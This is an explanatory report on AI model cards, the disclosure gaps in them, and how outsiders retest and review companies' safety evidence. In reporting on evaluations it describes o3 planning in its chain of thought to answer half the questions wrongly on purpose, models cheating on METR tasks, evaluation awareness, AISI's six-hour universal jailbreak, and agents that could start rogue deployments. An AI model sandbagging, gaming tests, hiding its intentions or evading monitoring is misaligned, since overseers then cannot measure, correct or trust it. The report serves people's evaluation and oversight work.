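Of several attempts to measure how much companies disclose, the broadest is *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which checked 100 model cards for standard categories of information. Technical categories appeared in more than 90% of the cards, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. The largest developers did better than these figures suggest. In a closer comparison of five companies, the study found the most extensive safety evaluations in OpenAI's GPT-5 card and the most detailed reporting on the system as a whole in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 card.

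STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), covers a narrower subject in more detail. It has 28 criteria, in six categories, for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It is meant to ensure that a report contains enough information for third parties to judge the quality of a test, and it includes examples of good reporting. A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), applied the criteria to three companies' reports from the spring of 2025. The companies had published those reports before the standard existed, so the gaps in them were not refusals to follow it.

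The Future of Life Institute grades whole companies, using public documents and the survey answers described earlier. For its summer 2025 index, a panel of experts assessed seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. Because the indicators also cover matters such as governance, a company's grade may be a poor measure of the quality of any one system card.

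Ranking models by their published safety results is harder still. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares ten models on seven indicators, including resistance to attack, transparency and how easily outsiders can audit them, but 13 of the 70 values in its table are estimates. Its combined safety scores range from about 0.43 to 0.78, a much wider spread than the models' capability scores. The paper itself plays down the ranking, and part of the spread could reflect missing data and differences in how organisations ran the underlying tests.

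Even a perfect completeness score wouldn't show that a company's tests were good. A company could put ten easy questions to its model, fully document the questions, the grading and the model version, and satisfy every item on a checklist with a worthless test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a completeness score, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high score as evidence that their tests were good. It also notes that some information exists only in the records of how people ran a test, so a score based on published documents misses it.

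### What a company leaves out

A company can mislead readers with a system card in which every number is correct. Suppose it runs 20 safety tests on a new model that is exactly as safe as the old one. Chance alone will push about ten scores up and ten down. If the company publishes only the ten that went up, the new model will look safer. No checklist would reveal the omission, because all ten published tests could be fully documented.

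A company has similar freedom in choosing which models to compare against. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google compared the new model sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. thezvi accused Google of choosing between them so that Argon always won, most clearly on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Google may have had other reasons, such as missing results for one of the older models, but a table with both models in every row would remove the doubt.

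Some omissions have innocent explanations. R&D World noted that neither OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's for Mythos Preview compared the two models directly, but Anthropic had published its card two weeks before GPT-5.5 came out and had not put Mythos Preview on general release. A company may also sensibly drop a test because its models now get nearly everything right, though this can leave a gap in the evidence. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complained that Anthropic's autonomy tests for the model were "fully saturated" and that the company was relying on its general impression instead.

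Companies publish some results that make them look bad. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reported that the model refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model Anthropic evaluated in one set of tests. The company ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. In its November 2026 card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI included outside findings that disagreed with its own. According to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's biological tests showed little progress over GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research, an external evaluator, found large improvements. Such admissions make it less likely that a company is publishing only good news, but readers still can't tell how many results it hasn't published.

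A company could answer that question by publishing its list of tests before running them and then accounting for every test on the list, which researchers in other fields call preregistration. Failing that, it could run the same tests on the same older models for each system card and explain any changes. Readers could then notice when a test had been dropped, even without access to the company's files.

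### Late, missing and revised cards

Companies sometimes release a model before publishing its system card, or never publish one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its card some weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. That label did not reduce the risk to people who were already using the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April and told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate card because the model was not a frontier model. OpenAI's reason is the better one if GPT-4.1 was no more dangerous than models the company had already tested, and a short card with the results would have let readers check whether that was true.

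Companies also change cards after publishing them, though most changes are trivial. For example, Anthropic corrected one score in the Opus 4.6 card from 70.7% to 70.6%. A change to the Opus 4.5 card was more serious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model now states that an earlier version "incorrectly reported" which questions from ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles, the company had used in training. Anthropic had written that it trained only on the public training questions, but it had also used public test questions. The published scores came from a separate set that Anthropic had not trained on, so the mistake didn't invalidate them.

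Anthropic lists such changes at the front of its cards. Where a company doesn't, readers need an archived copy to notice them, and that copy may have to be saved soon after the card is published. According to thezvi, OpenAI edited its GPT-6.2 card on launch day, changing a passage that said AI self-improvement was coming to say that it might happen one day.

A revised threshold can mislead more than a revised score, because two cards can both state that a model is below the threshold while referring to different thresholds. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed its threshold for biology and chemistry. Previously, a model would reach it by significantly helping people trying to make novel weapons. Now the model would have to substitute for scarce human experts. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi pointed out that Anthropic called this a clarification in the card but a revision in the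 RSP itself. He considered the new threshold strictly harder to reach, which seems right, since a tool can help an expert a great deal without replacing one. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic again cited the model's limited ability to substitute for scarce expertise.

### What companies could disclose safely

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. A full account of a biological weapons test might teach someone how to make one, and a working jailbreak is useful to attackers until the company fixes it. Published questions can also end up in later models' training data, which spoils the test. Anthropic's use of public ARC-AGI-1 questions shows how easily this happens, and why the organisation behind those puzzles keeps some of them private. Companies also want to protect commercial secrets. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its November assessment,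 and told METR it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

These reasons justify withholding test questions, successful attacks and training methods, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold the facts missing from the Opus 5.5 passage. A company can usually state how many questions it asked, how many attempts the model had, which checkpoint it tested and when, who graded the answers, and the margin of error. It can also state how many tests it ran but did not report. None of this would help anyone build a weapon. A rival might learn something from a detailed account of elicitation, but little from the number of attempts.

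If a company publishes a threshold before the tests, its staff may aim for results just below it. Keeping the threshold secret is worse for the reader, because the company can then choose it after seeing the result.

A company can give the dangerous details in full to a small group and a summary to everyone else. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with government AI safety institutes. It still argues for more public detail, so that a wider range of experts could find weaknesses in the methods. Institute access and public detail both seem necessary, because an institute can examine the dangerous questions but may miss a statistical mistake that an outsider would quickly spot.

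### Statements that can turn out to be wrong

A system card puts specific, dated statements by the company on record, even if nobody verifies them at release. Employees who know a statement is false can contradict it, later documents may conflict with it, and in some places a false statement may bring legal penalties. Anthropic's successive estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.88 times were useful for this reason. If Anthropic had not given a figure in the Haiku 5.5 card, METR could not have explained why its own figure differed.

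Comparing the wording of successive cards can also raise new questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, says the company had assessed its Fable 5 model as posing "very low alignment risk". The Opus 5.5 card, published two months later, describes the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The two assessments may not cover the same thing, so the missing "very" doesn't prove that Anthropic had become more worried. But a journalist or regulator could quote both documents and ask the company about the difference.

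Readers can't check a vague statement against later events. Google wrote in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon that its red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". If the card gives no figure for those thresholds, almost nothing that happens after the launch could show the claim to be false.

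## Testing the model again from outside

An outsider who doubts a number in a system card can try to reproduce it by putting the same or similar questions to the model, scoring the answers and comparing the result with the company's. This is fairly routine for a maths benchmark with one right answer per question. Safety tests are harder to repeat, because two honest teams can get quite different numbers from the same model if they run the test differently.

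### What the outsider has to match

Even after release, outside testers can easily test the wrong version of a model. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of models being retired, shows that the name "gpt-4" in its developer interface came to refer to a snapshot from June 2023. Anyone who then requested "gpt-4" was not testing the model OpenAI launched on 14 March.

The evaluator also has to know whether a claim is about the model or the product. When a test of the whole product ends in a refusal, the refusal may have come from the model or from a separate filter. Testing the model alone shows what protection would remain if an attacker got past the filters. A company's claim about its product can be true even if the model alone fails badly.

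Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Suppose it answers a certain request one time in 20. An evaluator who asks once will probably see a refusal, while a user who asks 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. To repeat a company's result, the evaluator needs to know how many times the company asked each question and whether it counted one bad answer in several tries as a failure.

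Evaluators then have to decide which answers are bad. When there are thousands of answers, they often have another language model grade them using written rules, and it makes mistakes. Some evaluators also read the tested model's raw chain of thought, which can reveal that the model gave a wrong answer on purpose.

How much of this an outsider can do depends on the access the company gives. An evaluator may have several of these kinds at once:

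| Access | What it lets an evaluator test | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| The product as customers get it | Whether the whole system gives harmful answers | Whether the model or a filter stopped a request |
| The public API (the interface for software developers) | Behaviour under the evaluator's own instructions, over thousands of automated runs | How unreleased versions behave |
| The API with outer filters relaxed | What the model itself refuses | How much the filters would have caught |
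| A "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request | The model's full ability in a dangerous subject | How hard it is for an attacker to reach that ability |
| The raw chain of thought | Whether the model planned to deceive or underperform | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
| Fine-tuning, or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | What a determined attacker could turn the model into | How the company's own product behaves |

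OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company gives assessors models intended for the public by default, and deeper access when a test requires it. OpenAI decides when that is. For GPT-5, it gave cybersecurity and biosafety testers the model both with and without safeguards, and let several organisations read the model's chain of thought directly.

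OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts with assessors. The contracts make the outputs of unreleased models confidential, including those of unreleased snapshots. An assessor who tested an early checkpoint may still need OpenAI's written approval to publish its outputs, even after the finished model is released. Researchers who test the released version through the public API have more freedom, but their results come too late to influence the release.

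Outsiders are also losing access to OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning service, which the company is closing. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs. After that, anyone who wants to find out how dangerous further training could make an OpenAI model will need either the company's help or a model whose weights it has published.

### Re-running "82% less likely"

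OpenAI used what it called "our internal evaluations" to measure the 82% drop in answers to disallowed requests and the 40% gain in factual answers, both relative to GPT-3.5. An outsider would therefore need OpenAI's materials to repeat the measurements, and OpenAI published only some of the materials needed for the 82% figure.

| Needed for a repeat | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| The prompts | A description ("a challenging set of prompts") and a few examples |
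| The number of prompts and of runs | Nothing |
| GPT-4 as launched | Access through the API, until 26 March 2026 |
| The older model | Two candidates in a chart, without saying which one the 82% refers to |
| The scoring rules | A sample rubric for a classifier used in training, which may not be the one that scored the test |
| Each model's failure rate | Bars in a chart, without figures |

The choice of older model affects the comparison. The chart in the system card has bars for two GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reported that people preferred GPT-4's answers on 70.2% of prompts when compared with one version of GPT-3.5, but on only 61.1% when compared with the Turbo version. The main text of the technical report gives only the higher figure.

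The choice of prompts can matter even more. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o on several sets of prompts. Unsafe answers fell from 2% to 1% on the standard set, from 17% to 15% on a more challenging one, and from 5.5% to 2% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Depending on the set, OpenAI could accurately have described GPT-4.5 as about 50%, 12% or 64% less likely than GPT-4o to answer unsafely.

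So an outsider who wrote new prompts in 2023 and measured a drop of 60% would not have refuted the 82% figure. Refuting it would have required the original prompts, which OpenAI could reasonably keep private to stop later models training on them. But OpenAI could have published the failure rates without releasing the prompts, as it did for GPT-4.5. The GPT-4.5 card also names some prompt sets that outsiders can obtain.

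The 40% figure has similar gaps. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on nine internal tests designed to provoke factual mistakes. If both figures describe the same tests, GPT-3.5 scored about 47.5% and GPT-4 about 66.5%. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with a human's ideal answer. To repeat the tests, an outsider would need those ideal answers as well as the questions, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a long answer is accurate.

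OpenAI also used TruthfulQA, a public test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Anyone can run it, but OpenAI disclosed that it had not checked GPT-4's post-training data for the test's questions. A second team could therefore reproduce the score without knowing how much of it came from memorized answers.

Outsiders came closest to repeating OpenAI's figures on toxic language. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of around 100,000 prompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an outside study, used the same set and found that both models were much less toxic than the older GPT-3 models under ordinary instructions. This supports the claim that OpenAI's training reduced toxicity, but OpenAI's own comparison was between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The researchers also added their own conditions, such as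 telling the models that they did not need to obey OpenAI's content policy.

Even with everything published, a small repeat of the test would be imprecise. If OpenAI's rates are right, 1,000 prompts would produce about 7 toxic answers from GPT-4 and 65 from GPT-3.5. That is a reduction of 89%, but with such small counts the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 76% to 95%. An outsider could confirm a large improvement but couldn't tell a reduction of 82% from one of 89%.

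It is probably too late to repeat the testing now. OpenAI shut down the launch version of GPT-4 in March 2026 and set 23 October as the shutdown date for the June 2023 snapshot and a late version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. It says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, so a repeat might still be possible, but it would need the cooperation of the company whose claim is in question.

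### What zero failures can show

Suppose an evaluator runs n independent trials and sees no failures at all. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests.

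With 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.3%. If people then use the model ten million times, the result is compatible with up to 30,000 failures. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the bound to one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million clean trials.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is usually the weaker assumption. A few users will spend days looking for a way around a model's safeguards and will share what they find. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of a test.

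### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results on 27 August. Both companies tested through the public API and relaxed some outer filters so the tests could run.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A version of Claude played the user and invented unusual situations for four OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's own. Another Claude model scored the conversations, usually without seeing which model it was scoring. The misuse scores were averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

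By these scores, OpenAI's o3 was at least as well behaved as Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, and a simple direct request was usually enough. But when the team let a different Claude agent investigate each model 50 times without a list of situations to try, o3 no longer did better than the Claude models. The team also warned that the absolute scores meant little, because they depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts.

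OpenAI's half relied more on fixed questions. OpenAI (2025) put 60 forbidden requests to Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, each in about 20 variations, such as translating the request or asking how people did the thing in the past. The Claude models appeared slightly easier to trick than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read many of the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from the automatic grader's mistakes.

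One of these mistakes concerned a landlord who wanted a polite way to turn away families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 declined and suggested lawful criteria for choosing tenants, which the grader counted as a success. Opus 4 suggested lawful criteria without first declining, and the grader counted that as a failure. Anyone who saw only the scores would have thought Opus 4 had helped the landlord discriminate.

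The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, but the variations of one request in this test are closely related. Sixty requests in 20 variations make about 1,200 trials, and if these were independent, a result with no failures would give a bound of 0.25%. If a model treats all variations of a request alike, the evaluator has only 60 independent trials and a bound of about 5%.

OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios designed to get the models to cheat or lie, 100 times each, and counted the scenarios in which a model never did either. By the same rule, a model that behaved well in all 100 runs of a scenario could still misbehave in up to 3% of runs. OpenAI had developed nearly all the scenarios by testing them on its own smaller reasoning models, which might have given Claude an advantage, but it found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

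Neither company was checking a particular number that the other had published. OpenAI treated Anthropic's findings about o3 as outside support for its own, which seems reasonable, since a competitor has little reason to praise the model. Other researchers can use the test materials Anthropic has released, but they will soon be unable to repeat Anthropic's half of the exercise. According to a November 2026 version of the retirement list, OpenAI will shut down o3 on 11 December, and GPT-4.1 and the remaining versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027.

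### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In some attempts the model cheated, meaning it got a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored those attempts.

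The estimate of a model's ability is lower if evaluators count the attempts in which it cheated as failures rather than successes. There are reasons for either choice. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task honestly, though it might have done so if the task had no flaw to exploit. For some dangers, the ability to find and exploit a flaw is also what the evaluator should worry about.

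The choice of how to score cheating changed the result by a factor of about 24, from a day and a half of skilled work to nearly seven weeks. METR did not regard the June figures as robust, and it showed this by publishing all three. If it had published only one, a second team could have run the same tasks on the same model, scored the cheating differently and concluded that METR was badly wrong.

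### Six hours against GPT-5.5

Government institutes also test models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI found that it was the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours.

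OpenAI planned to offer the model to the public and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. AISI's experts attacked those safeguards too, and in six hours they found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own external testers had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, but AISI could not verify this.

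The episode shows why it is easier to refute a safety claim than to confirm it. One working jailbreak was enough to prove that the safeguards AISI tested were not secure. If AISI's experts had found nothing in six hours, they would have shown only that the safeguards could withstand six hours of their work.

But the refutation applied only to the version AISI had tested. Once OpenAI changed the safeguards, the public again had to rely on the company's word. OpenAI may well have fixed the problem, and Transformer noted that the company also monitors users and can ban them, so it doesn't depend only on preventing jailbreaks. Another six hours of testing on the final configuration would have provided useful evidence, because the same experts had already shown what they could do in that time.

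An apparent refutation can also be wrong. The grader's mistakes in the 2025 cross-tests made Claude look less safe than it was. An evaluator who finds a failure should therefore publish the model's answer where that is safe, or at least show it to the company and another expert. Checking one alleged failure this way is usually quick, which is another reason refuting a claim takes less work than confirming it.

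### Weak attempts and models that recognise a test

The 2025 cross-tests give some idea of how much elicitation matters. Anthropic's team had built its software for Claude, and the software gave OpenAI's models an unfamiliar way to use tools. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all conversations. In a separate test of whether models could carry out sabotage unnoticed, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their own software, which did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns.

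OpenAI found a similar effect in a milder test, in which the model had to act as a maths tutor without giving away the answers. OpenAI's models accept instructions at two levels, a system message and a developer message. Claude has no equivalent of the developer message, so OpenAI used only the system message to keep the comparison fair. When OpenAI added the developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1, which had done less well, rose above 0.75. An outsider who didn't know about this option would have underestimated how well the models could follow the rule.

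However, in tests of dangerous abilities and of jailbreaks, weak elicitation usually makes a model look safer than it is. Lack of time often limits elicitation. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, had four business days with GPT-6 Astra and narrowed its assessment. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that 20 business days are often necessary.

Evaluation awareness is harder to fix, because giving the evaluator more time doesn't remove it. In one of OpenAI's 2025 scenarios, the prompt described the task as a test of o3's capabilities and led o3 to believe that a high score would cause it to lose knowledge. In its chain of thought, o3 planned to answer exactly half the questions correctly and chose which ones to get wrong. An evaluator without access to the chain of thought would have seen only a mediocre score.

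This shows what a model may do once it knows it is being tested, but not how often o3 would recognise a test by itself, since the prompt revealed that it was one. Access to the chain of thought may also help less with some models than with others. OpenAI found that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception even when it was deceiving.

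By 2026, some people inside the companies thought the problem was getting worse. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where they believe nobody is watching. This is one insider's judgement, and he didn't say how often this happens, but it is more credible because he was admitting a weakness in his own employer's tests. Mallen was more optimistic. He thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to serve any goal far beyond the task itself.

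If a model does behave differently when it recognises a test, the 3/n rule bounds its failure rate only in tests. Even after a million trials without a failure, its failure rate in real use could be anything. A single bad answer would still count, because it would show that the model can fail even when it adjusts its behaviour to pass.

### What a repeat test says about earlier work

A repeat test measures the model rather than the work behind it, though comparing versions can give a little evidence of that work. OpenAI reported that the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, while the version after RLHF did much better. Post-training seems to have made most of the difference, but a reader can't tell how long it took. Outsiders would need the base model or an early checkpoint to make the same comparison, and OpenAI put neither on general sale.

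It is also hard to judge from a bad result how much effort a company put into its safeguards. AISI's experts beat GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, but OpenAI may have spent months building them. The experts needed to find only one method of attack that OpenAI had failed to block.

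## Reviewing a company's internal evidence

The evidence of how a company built and tested its safeguards is in its own files, so an evaluator has to read the company's methods, its records, and the reasoning that led from the results to a decision. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have both allowed such reviews under nondisclosure agreements, and METR has published detailed accounts of several.

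### Confirming the company's tests or running different ones

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI companies, distinguishes confirming a developer's assessment from testing its robustness. An outsider confirms an assessment by working within the developer's framework and checking whether the company did the tests properly and whether the results support its conclusions. An outsider tests robustness by choosing different methods to see whether the safety claim still holds. AISI was testing robustness when it attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards.

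A company that ran weak tests and reported them accurately would pass a review that checks whether it did what it said, but might fail a review of how robust the tests were. A claim about six months of safety work is mainly about what the company did, so it needs the first kind of review.

The Forum describes three ways to review a company's internal evidence. In a replication, the evaluator runs the company's tests again. In a methodology review, the evaluator reads the design of the tests and judges whether they measure the right thing, for instance whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or just textbook knowledge. In a holistic review, the evaluator follows the whole argument from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough.

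Reviewers who rely on reading can miss problems. The Forum notes that a methodology review can't catch mistakes in how staff ran a test. A holistic review relies on documents that describe how safeguards are supposed to work, which may not be how they work in practice.

### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, so anyone could download and retrain it, and OpenAI could not withdraw it or add safeguards later. Before the release, the company therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as it could by training it to comply with harmful requests and to excel at biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the retrained model was still less capable than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below "High" capability, a danger threshold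 in its Preparedness Framework.

Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked for a review of its methods instead. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang as the reviewers.

According to METR (2025), OpenAI first gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The draft's results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, on which OpenAI had already tried the method. The reviewers also had an hour to question the paper's writers. The review came early enough for their advice to change the experiment on gpt-oss, but they were therefore largely judging a plan.

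OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. A recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, improve the elicitation or add a test, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

Within those limits, METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. It was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not yet beaten the experts' scores, so a flaw in it could have changed OpenAI's view of how dangerous a model was.

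An earlier version of ProtocolQA did overstate the models' scores, and OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. OpenAI also gave gpt-oss extra training on laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors. It then wrote a similar test based on 52 procedures that were not available online, and all the models scored below the expert threshold on that test too. These substantial changes made the experiment a better test of the worst case.

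OpenAI reported that it had acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from the three reviewers, including 9 of the 12 they had called highly urgent. It published its reasons for rejecting the other three urgent ones. One was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it reflects real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap. Another was to let the models make several attempts at every test and keep the best, but OpenAI expected little further gain from this. Any expert can assess the argument for keeping ProtocolQA, but only someone who ran the tests could check how much the extra attempts would add.

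METR was least satisfied with OpenAI's answer about the threshold. It had asked for clear criteria for calling a model "High", and OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not tell METR what they were or how it had registered them.

In the model card, OpenAI lists its clarification of these criteria among the recommendations it implemented, so anyone who read only the model card would have thought OpenAI had fully addressed the recommendation. METR counted it as only partly addressed, which probably explains why OpenAI says it implemented nine of METR's 17 recommendations while METR's table adds up to eight.

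METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, which appeared in October, eleven weeks after the release. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one, on the grounds that drafts are confidential. METR said its conclusions stayed the same. But the reference was in the passage about thresholds, where comparing the two versions would have helped readers see how far OpenAI had responded.

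### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has done holistic reviews for Anthropic. The first covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not quite negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. METR spent more than two months checking that argument, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

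Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a critique of it by an internal team whose job is to find weaknesses in the company's safety work. METR also received sample data from the alignment tests in the Claude 4 system card, and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds.

METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability that mattered for the thresholds. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption, and why. Its answers were company attestations, and METR did not have permission to publish them.

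Anthropic had to correct at least one of its answers to METR. It first said that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. This matters because a model that loses points for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down, which makes the chain of thought poor evidence of what the model intends. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic may not have known the answer the first time, but if METR had accepted it, METR would have based its assessment on a mistake.

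METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to catch misrepresentations. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR approach them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had conducted only one interview and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The method is good, but one employee can know only part of what a company did. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into its newer models.

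Anthropic changed its report substantially in response to METR's comments. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

The next review, of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, took about three weeks in February and March 2026. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR five passages it had removed from the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But METR was uncertain about one of the four supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It thought evaluation awareness could have made the results look better than they should.

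Some of METR's doubts came from comparing documents. Anthropic wrote in the report that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the system card, three of them had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them but did not know enough about the process to say how much.

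Anthropic privately told METR that there were methodological problems in Anthropic's experiments on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a harmful side task unnoticed. The model had probably done worse on the test than the company reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's abilities but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. METR could not have learned about the problems from the published score, and an outsider who repeated the test and got a lower score would not have known whether the mistake was Anthropic's or their own.

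METR also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it isn't available before a model's release, so the same review done in time to influence the launch would have given weaker assurance.

Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of this review, a right METR hopes to limit to redactions in future. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR (2026) published its reviews of both the February and the March versions of the report, with a list of the differences. Readers could therefore see which criticisms Anthropic had answered, which they could not do for the thresholds in the gpt-oss review. METR also promised to update its review if Anthropic's final public version changed in ways that affected METR's opinion.

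### Four companies in one review

METR chose the question for its next project itself: whether the AI agents that companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the resulting pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered 16 February to 16 March.

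Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its AI was improving. METR combined this information with its own tests and with published material such as system cards. In the Forum's terms, METR was partly testing robustness and partly relying on what the companies told it.

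METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made small corrections and additions in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve or block the report. However, OpenAI did have to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

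METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but that they lacked the means to make one highly robust, meaning able to keep running despite serious security and monitoring. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

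The finding concerns internal deployment, which claims about testing before release tend to leave out. METR assessed the companies at a particular moment rather than at each model's launch, so its report can't be used to confirm how carefully any one model was tested. It does cover the period when only insiders have access to a model.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the pilot as "the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date". That may well be true, but METR also said it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

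Any company could leave the pilot silently until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. The four that stayed may not be typical, because a company whose private report looked bad could easily leave.

The companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR promised to mention a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledged was subjective. Some interesting details that supported METR's main claims were removed without a note.

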